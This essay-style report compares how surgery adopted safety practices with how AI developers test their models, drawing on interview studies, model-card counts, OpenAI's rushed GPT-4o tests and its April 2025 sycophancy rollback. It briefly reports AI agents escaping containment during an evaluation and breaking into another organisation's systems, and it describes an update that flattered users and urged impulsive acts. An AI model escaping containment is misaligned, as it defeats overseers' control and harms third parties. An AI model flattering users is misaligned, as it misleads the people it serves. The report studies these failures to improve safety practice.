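If the full test costs $5 million, doing only the paperwork costs $500,000, and the penalty is $20 million, the inspector must catch more than 22.5% of offenders to make running the test cheaper on average. If there is only a published document and no inspection, the chance of being caught is close to zero.

So researchers can check the prediction fairly only where nobody inspects. If they compared test records with computer logs there and found that staff carried out imposed tests as faithfully as tests the staff had helped to design, the prediction would be wrong.

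### Standing and teaching

Machine-learning teams will adopt safety procedures faster once careful work brings status and respected people train others to do it. Halsted's trainees and Lister's former dressers spread surgical methods this way. Gawande holds that norms change through "people talking to people". According to Harvard Medical School, he tried to apply this idea in India through the BetterBirth Project, which used face-to-face mentoring to spread childbirth practices that many health workers already knew but often did not use.

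AI companies could reward care through promotion, authorship or pay. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports interviews in which practitioners described bonuses for staff who had reported hazards in writing before they came to light. Such bonuses reward foresight but could also encourage staff to file long lists of vague worries. A consultant in the same interviews complained that some organisations carried out hazard analysis mainly to placate newer recruits. If so, young engineers may respect careful work before their managers do.

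The order of events matters because people may gain standing for a practice only after it has been widely adopted. Once every surgeon practised asepsis, praising a colleague for it required no sacrifice. The prediction would be wrong if companies that began promoting people for safety work then adopted costly tests no sooner than similar companies that didn't promote people for it.

### Visible failures

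The surgical record only partly supports the prediction that a visible failure will change practice more than statistics do. Publicised deaths helped to bring in anaesthesia monitoring, while Semmelweis's figures persuaded few people for years. But President Garfield's death seems to have changed little in American surgery.

A clearer example comes from the US Navy, which adopted new safety practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the USS Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard (Dietterich, 2018, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). But people forget the disasters that led to no reform, so a fair test would list AI failures before anyone knew their effects. The list might include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another organisation's systems.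 The prediction would be wrong if companies changed their testing as often, and as lastingly, after published statistics as after publicised failures.

### Where the comparison fails

When a surgeon's patient died in the ward, the surgeon could hardly avoid knowing. The people harmed by an AI model may be strangers in another country, and a fraud victim may never learn that the swindler used a model. The worst harms may not have happened yet. But some AI failures resemble surgical ones. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui and Sittig (2026) propose that hospitals review errors and near misses involving clinical AI much as they review surgical deaths. This should work best where a known patient came to harm and the staff involved can say what they saw on the screen.

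Surgeons can also calculate death rates from their cases, but nobody can do the same for catastrophic AI failure. A clean record does not show that the risk is low. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in 1986. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to one in eight on each flight. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers had documented damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, while NASA came to treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. An AI company's clean record is even weaker evidence of safety, because each model differs from the last and a more capable one may fail in ways that its predecessors could not.

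The prediction about visible failures is also less comforting for AI. After the Challenger disaster, investigators could establish what had happened and recommend reforms. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for anyone to learn from. If so, a profession that waited for such a failure before reforming would have no chance to correct its mistakes.

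Competition also discourages delay more in AI than it did in surgery. Surgeons competed for patients, but boiling instruments did not delay a hospital's opening by months. An AI company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to a rival that launches first. A rule that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage, as the national monitoring standards did for American anaesthetists. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry-run bodies were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and recommends ways for AI companies to use similar bodies. But a voluntary body cannot restrain a company that declines to join, and that company gains most when all the others slow down.

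The two fields also differ in who makes the decision. A Victorian surgeon chose his own dressings, and nobody could overrule him. At an AI company, an engineer may want another two weeks of testing, but executives set the release date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have internal panels that discuss how to develop and review new systems safely, and that leaders' commitment and incentives affect how a company manages risk. Surveys of engineers can therefore leave out the most important decision. The prediction about standing must also cover executives, who are more likely to delay a launch if investors and other executives respect them for it.

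### When doubt about a test is sound

Antisepsis worked, even if carbolic acid was a crude way to achieve it. But some AI safety tests may measure very little, so a team that skips one may be showing good judgement.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for risks the designers already knew about, and 79% relied mainly or solely on pass/fail rates, which don't measure how bad each failure would be. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks of all kinds, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores two points higher is safer or scored higher by chance.

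A high score can also hide a common failure. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by how often real users make such requests. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it was about three times as likely to answer a sexual request. But hateful requests made up 0.14% of real queries, and sexual ones 5.93%. In every 100,000 queries, the model would therefore answer about 7 hateful requests and about 900 sexual ones, more than a hundred times as many. (The paper's figure for sexual requests is equivalent to 120, which does not follow from its own formula.) A company that looked only at refusal rates would greatly underestimate this difference.

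Even some people who build safety benchmarks have doubts about them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five of these people, four of whom worked in industry. Those four did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, relying instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. One interviewee had published a benchmark and never learned whether anybody had adopted it. Another, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Five interviews are too few to represent the industry, but they suggest that people can take safety seriously without using published benchmarks.

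A skipped test is therefore ambiguous, and it helps to ask how the team used the time it saved. A team that drops a weak benchmark and spends the week on red-teaming is much like Lawson Tait, who stopped using carbolic acid but still insisted on cleanliness. A team that simply launches a week earlier can't defend its choice in the same way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, aims to improve safety evaluation but acknowledges that people could use its findings to argue against doing it at all.

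Safety research can also backfire in a way that has no close parallel in surgery. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that work meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable, and so bring greater dangers sooner. The nearest surgical equivalent is Bennett's complaint in 1903 that safer surgery tempted surgeons to operate too often, but each needless operation endangered only one patient.

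### Borrowing a safety culture

Many researchers want AI companies to copy high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Dietterich lists five of their habits: they study every failure and near miss, distrust simple explanations, keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing, practise responding to surprises, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. He argues that society should not use AI where the organisation around it cannot achieve high reliability, and gives the example of a police officer in a gunfight, who has no time to check whether a face-recognition alert is false. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same habits for a proposed code of research conduct.

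The related idea of safety culture came from the nuclear industry. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by visiting nuclear sites, reading procedures and interviewing staff about their attitudes to risk. Researchers have proposed similar audits for AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The grades reflect what the companies wrote, so a company with good safety habits but a sparse framework would have scored badly.

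In a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim argued for a safety culture and explained why it would be hard to create. Audits and standards help people who care about safety but become box-ticking among those who don't. A safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI developers lack. It also grows out of routines such as drills and checklists, which suit dangers that staff meet regularly, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Manheim thought red-teaming, risk analysis and audits might partly replace those routines.

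Others have raised a stronger objection in online discussions of AI safety. They argue that pilots and power-station operators repeat well-understood tasks and soon learn of their mistakes, while AI researchers are building something new. If a company imports an expensive practice that does not suit its work, staff will skip parts of it. Usually nothing bad will happen, so skipping will become normal, and the company will be left with a useless practice and staff who are used to ignoring rules. Some participants thought that chip design and self-driving car development were better models, because companies in those fields often employ a separate team solely to find faults before release. Even a sceptic accepted one lesson from aviation, that junior crew members are often too timid to tell a captain he is making a mistake.

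The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from safety norms the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues add that a company can complete every evaluation while the standard for passing slowly loosens, so counting completed tests would not reveal the problem. They suggest looking at when companies revise their safety rules. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events such as a rival's launch. They admit that they have no proof that drift is happening, and that AI companies are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was. Their test will be hard to apply when a rival's launch and new safety findings arrive in the same month.

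Kroll and colleagues reject the claim that AI is too new for the lessons of older industries to apply, and cite site reliability engineering as evidence that software companies can learn them. But they warn against treating culture as something that can be installed like an operating system. In experiments, for instance, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect when colleagues knew that the dissent was an exercise. In their view, the important thing is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a safety concern as decisive. For staged deployment, Barkett and colleagues would have people independent of the launch schedule decide whether the evidence justifies each wider release. Otherwise, those who want to stop have to prove the danger, as Challenger's engineers had to.

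Keeping an agreement to stop is also harder than writing one. A company that halts a project has to find other work for the team, and researchers who disagree with the decision can take their knowledge to a competitor. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading experts also leave employers they think are not serious about safety, so a company could lose staff whether it launches or waits.

According to *From Silos to Systems*, hazard analysis might help a company build a safety culture, but a company without such a culture is unlikely to pay for the analysis. The history of surgery suggests that leaders can sometimes overcome this problem by imposing the procedures, as happened in Bergmann's Berlin clinic. But surgeons of his time could check the results with bacterial cultures. An executive who imposed similar discipline on an AI team today would often have no comparable way to tell whether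 it was working.

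## What studies of machine-learning and software teams have found

Most of what researchers know about safety work inside AI companies comes from interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. All did some work on "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to find and reduce harms such as bias. Eleven did it on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some volunteers could not work out how to mention it in their performance reviews, so it did little for their standing at work.

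Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. Some interviewees used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Otherwise they had to justify their work by measures product teams already tracked, such as clicks and new users. Several argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, which is often true but persuades only managers who expect the problem to come to light.

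### Launch dates and product metrics

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when advice threatened a launch date, which senior managers set partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee recalled product teams answering, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when major changes cost the most.

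Companies also judged teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a large company had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company's priorities didn't change. Other staff offered engineers tools for checking whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. The engineers asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them, whereas surgeons who argued over Lister's results agreed on what counted as a death.

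Frequent reorganisations made the work even harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

Some ethics staff succeeded by changing how they presented their advice. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Her experience supports the prediction that teams first adopt steps that improve a result they already track. But this approach cannot help with harms that leave the product just as attractive to paying customers.

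Product managers, like ethics staff, reported pressure to launch quickly in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how they use generative AI. Their account is useful corroboration because ethics staff might exaggerate the pressure to excuse their own lack of influence. The product managers also had no incentive to slow down and tended to assume that somebody else was dealing with ethical problems. When Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about this, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

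Engineers who notice a danger may lack the power to act on it. In 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power* (2023). Bugs were the easiest concerns to resolve. When one engineer reported an error in software for checking the safety of construction cranes, the company investigated at once, because a series of widely reported crane accidents had made everyone nervous. The same engineer worried that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance, and suggested flagging borderline properties for a further check. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

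Another engineer told his manager that he would rather be fired than install a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered. Few people can take that risk. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, while those on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Many others may have doubts they never act on. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

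### Tests that come last

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites a survey in which 98% of leading experts agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should assess risks before release and bring in outside red teams. The paper's 17 interviews with people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it show how such tests can go wrong in practice.

Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. A serious finding at that stage could require redesigning the product. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later. Another red team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the weakness, and the team's leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

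Other testers worked through lists of banned words. One received four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Some of this testing concerned political content, so it is weak evidence about safety tests in other countries. But an engineer at an online retailer gave reasoning that could apply anywhere. He said regulators were unlikely to single out his company when violations were common, so it would avoid being the least compliant on AI safety but "aim to be the second least". If inspectors punish only the worst offender, other companies have little reason to do more than the paperwork.

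Even a team that tests willingly may not know what to do with the results. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, usually models that another company had trained (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements. For example, if a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents gets a low score for accuracy, the fault could lie in the team's instructions to the model, the search that finds the documents, the model itself or how these interact. The score does not show which, so the team needs further tests.

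One participant's team measured whether its chatbot's answers were supported by customers' documents. When the participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the score was bad, nobody answered. Another participant said that when problems turned up late, the response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." These teams had no rule, of the kind found in safety frameworks, that set in advance what action a result would lead to.

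A few participants had found ways around the problem. One began by listing what the product must never do, then turned each item into a requirement and linked every test to one, so that a failed test showed what had gone wrong. Another advised setting up the tests before building any features. Most teams were less systematic. Twelve participants described starting with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges it by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these as a sensible response to software whose quality is partly a matter of taste. Vibe checks are reasonable for judging the tone of a writing assistant but not for detecting rare harms, because by the rule of three, a hundred good answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

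Larger companies have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their systems. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which describes a tool to help people red-team AI models, observes that red-teaming in industry has to compete for time and attention within release cycles.

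### How far to trust the interviews

The people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may be more eager to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But the people who know of the most serious problems may be the least free to talk, so the bias could go in either direction.

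The samples are also too small to show how common a problem is. Even if van der Maden and colleagues had chosen their 19 participants at random, 17 cases would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 67% to 99%. They recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which makes the true share even less certain. Widder and colleagues say their results cannot show how widespread any concern is, because they sought out engineers who had one.

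Interviewees may also describe themselves too favourably. An ethics specialist whose advice was ignored has a reason to blame the launch date, and a manager has a reason to deny there was a problem. One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues "rarely surface" at his well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. In hospitals, researchers could compare staff reports with video from the operating theatre. AI companies rarely allow similar checks because they keep their red-teaming confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports 22 interviews that centred on datasets and papers the participants had already published, which made it harder for them to idealise their work. This method still misses tests that a company cancelled or kept secret.

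Few participants can be identified as staff of the leading AI companies. The companies in Ali and colleagues' study had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Van der Maden and colleagues chose to study people who use existing models. The interviews are therefore better evidence about ordinary product teams than about the executives who decide when to release the most capable models.

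Interviews can show how tests end up late, weak or ignored. Ethics staff, product managers and red-teamers described similar launch pressure in different years and countries, so it is unlikely to be just one group's grievance. The interviews cannot establish how often this pressure changes a release, or whether the product then does more harm.

### What developers write down

Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face can add a model card, a page that describes the model and how to use it. Writing one is a modest safety step, since a warning about the model's weaknesses may stop someone from using it where it would do harm. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section,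 for all the cards and for the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had trained a model but not where it might fail. They already know the training details, but they have to investigate a model's limitations and then publicize them. An internal study at Hugging Face found that developers considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. The counts cannot show whether developers did not know the limitations or preferred not to mention them.

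Writing time is probably not the main obstacle to documenting models. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, so a good card may bring a developer more users. But the employee was an expert, and 40 minutes would not cover new tests of a model's weaknesses.

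Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained standard text that model-building software appears to have inserted. Without those 542, the share of cards with such a section would have been 0.3% instead of 2.0%. The software gave readers information they would otherwise have lacked, but a completed section did not show that the developer had thought about the subject.

A more recent count suggests that safety information is still incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Details of limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were sparse or missing. The study cannot show whether documentation has improved since 2022, because it selected models differently from the earlier count and used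 a tool that may miss information written in an unexpected form.

Later studies with smaller samples found higher figures than the 2022 count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that roughly 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially, while over 90% described the model's architecture. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. Popularity probably explains part of the difference, since the most downloaded models in 2022 also had fuller cards. None of these studies checked whether the warnings were accurate or whether anyone acted on them.

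### Warnings during the work

Software companies have better evidence on what makes engineers act on a warning. Static analysis tools look for errors in code without running it. Facebook at first ran one overnight and gave engineers a list of the errors it found, and they fixed almost none. The company then showed the warnings during code review, when a colleague checks a change before it joins the main body of code, and engineers fixed about 70% of them.

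*Continuous Reasoning*, a summary of a Facebook paper on the tool, gives two reasons for the difference. An engineer who receives a warning about last week's code has to stop other work and remember how that code was meant to behave. It can also be hard to tell who should fix an old error, whereas a warning during review goes to the person who has just made the change. Late warnings also compete for engineers' attention. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) notes that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important warning may get lost among trivial ones.

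Google had similar experiences with static analysis tools, which check code for errors without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why developers ignore these tools. Some are slow or separate from developers' normal work. Others give warnings that nobody can act on, raise false alarms, or report errors that could happen in theory but never do in practice. Google moved its checks into the steps its engineers already followed, and the paper reports that they chose to fix thousands of problems a day before the code entered the company's shared codebase.

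The people who built these tools wrote the accounts, but a change from 0% to 70% is too large for their enthusiasm to explain. Part of the change may reflect the age of the code. Old code has often run for months without trouble, so an engineer who ignores a warning about it may be making a fair judgement. The share of warnings fixed also does not measure how many crashes or security breaches the tools prevented. Still, the accounts are consistent with what happened in Geneva, where nurses cleaned their hands more often once the hospital put alcohol rub beside every bed.

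An AI team could copy this by running a short automatic safety test whenever someone changes a model and sending that person the result at once. The approach suits tests that take minutes and point to a cause. It would not help much with the ambiguous scores that van der Maden and colleagues describe, or with expert red-teaming that takes weeks, which is too long for a code review.

Some software researchers argue that speed and safety support each other. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, regularly surveys software professionals about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. It has generally found that faster teams also have fewer failures. A plausible explanation is that teams that release often make smaller changes, which are easier to check and undo.

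But the respondents estimate their own teams' performance, and those who are proud of their team may overrate both its speed and its reliability. Skilled or well-funded teams may also be better at both, in which case a weak team would gain nothing by releasing more often. DORA mostly counts failures that engineers or users notice quickly, such as a website going down. A team that releases an AI model every month could learn quickly from such failures, yet not know that criminals were using the model to write convincing fraud letters.

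## AI companies that shortened safety tests or loosened commitments

Most of the evidence about the companies that build the most capable models comes from their own documents and from journalists who spoke to unnamed staff. Companies choose what to publish, and staff who talk to reporters are often unhappy, so an account is most reliable where the documents and the staff agree.

### The first frameworks

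In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It set AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely for later. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching, and that rivals would copy it.

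OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Staff would take safeguards into account and score each model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Both companies made these promises when the dangers still seemed some way off, so the promises were easy to keep at first.

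### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its framework. That July the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. One source said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI accepted much of this account. A representative of its preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The team had rehearsed the tests beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Executives agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which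 the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming.

This fallback was a good idea because it would have let OpenAI act on a warning and still keep its launch date, so people had little reason to explain a warning away. But testing had to fit around that fixed date, so the fallback helped only with problems that testers could find and understand within the week. Many employees expected the model to pass, and there is no evidence that a longer test would have changed the decision. The representative recalled that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

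OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch. The tests themselves may have been done on time, but outsiders could not point out gaps in them until people were already using the model.

Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the latest ones three days late. In its published record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days produced better tests, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, an omission that can make a model look less capable than it is. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also allowed more time to pass between them. Anthropic reported these lapses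 itself, whereas the public learned about the week of GPT-4o tests from a newspaper.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests further. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper they now had "just days" for work that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious.

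TechBriefly adds that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. Suppose that they have the same chance of discovering a particular flaw every day, and that it takes them 60 days on average. Their chance of finding it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/60)

This gives a 95% chance of finding the flaw in a six-month test and an 11% chance in a one-week test. Real testing is less regular, but a test that lasts days will usually miss a flaw that takes months to find.

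OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. By the formula, if automation made the search ten times as fast, a week of testing would find the flaw 69% of the time. To match six months, the search would have to be about 26 times as fast. Such a speedup is quite possible for flaws that a program can look for, since a computer can send a model a million requests overnight, but automation helps much less with a flaw that nobody has thought of testing for.

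Testers often examined a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that OpenAI was still training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. OpenAI had also given GPT-4o extra training to see whether it could then solve a particular biological task, but its safety report on o3-mini gave no such results for models newer than GPT-4o.

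Outside evaluators also had little time. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. OpenAI later wrote that it had given outside testers early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards, and had sometimes given them direct access to a model's written reasoning. Such access makes each day of testing more useful, but some experiments still take a long time.

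In 2025, several companies published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1 in April because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. The exemptions that Google and OpenAI claimed had some justification, since a full report on every minor model would waste effort. But each company decided for itself which models counted as experimental or minor, and many people could use the models either way.

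### The rival-release clause

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's earlier framework and reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

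Under the new framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

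These conditions, particularly the public admission, would make the clause awkward to use. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, criminals can already use it, so a second such model adds less danger than the first did. Each company in turn could honestly conclude that relaxing its own rules made little difference. The promise to remain more protective limits how far OpenAI could relax its rules, but that limit falls if the least careful competitor weakens its safeguards.

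Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a second change, which removed mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Investigators can find campaigns that a test would not predict, but only after they have begun. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objected more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

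Barkett and colleagues suggested judging such revisions by whether they follow new information about safety or a competitor's move. OpenAI's revision shows signs of both. The company cited lessons from its own testing and from outside experts, and it clarified some requirements. It also made competitors' conduct a factor in the rules, and expanded its automated tests so that they could "keep up" with more frequent releases.

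### The sycophantic update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week after the launch, the company published an unusually frank explanation of how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

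The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Other changes in the update included better use of the model's memory of a user and of recent data. Staff had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

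The company then put the update through its usual checks before release. The table shows what each check covered and what it found.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations that could stop a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
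| A/B test | Ratings and usage by a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced model designers | Some felt that the model was "slightly" off |

OpenAI calls the last of these "vibe checks", a term product teams elsewhere also use for judging a model by feel. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the expert testers explicitly flagged it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

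Staff therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few colleagues felt uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed, and said the biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and user trials ahead of the experts' judgment (Willison, 2025).

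The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the trial measured that same approval. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but it still would not have shown whether the answers were good for the people who liked them. If half of users approve, a trial with 10,000 people measures the approval rate to within about one percentage point, and a trial with a million people measures it to within about a tenth of a point.

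Before ether, speed was a convenient way to judge a surgeon, and a quick operation usually helped the patient. User approval is a similarly convenient measure of a chatbot's usefulness, and often a fair one. It becomes less reliable when a company trains the model to win approval, because flattering users is easier than giving them better answers.

OpenAI had reason not to always trust its experts over its numbers. Their warning was vague, and testers may have felt similar unease about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI did not report how often that had happened, and it had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, too few to establish how good the experts' instincts were. But wrongly delaying the update would have done less harm than wrongly releasing it. Another week of testing would have done the company little harm, since users already had a working version.

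OpenAI watched the update for two days after its release and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Large-scale use had revealed a problem that the small trial missed, partly because staff were now looking at more than ratings.

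OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, could block a release as established safety risks did. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or expert judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial to collect direct feedback from users, and promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

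This supports the prediction that a visible failure changes practice more readily than statistics do. OpenAI's researchers had been studying the risk before April, but the company made it part of its launch process only after it had to withdraw a product publicly. The new rule also gives expert testers more influence, because they no longer need quantitative evidence to stop a launch. It does not make the decision easier when the experts are unsure and the launch date is close.

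### Anthropic's promise to pause

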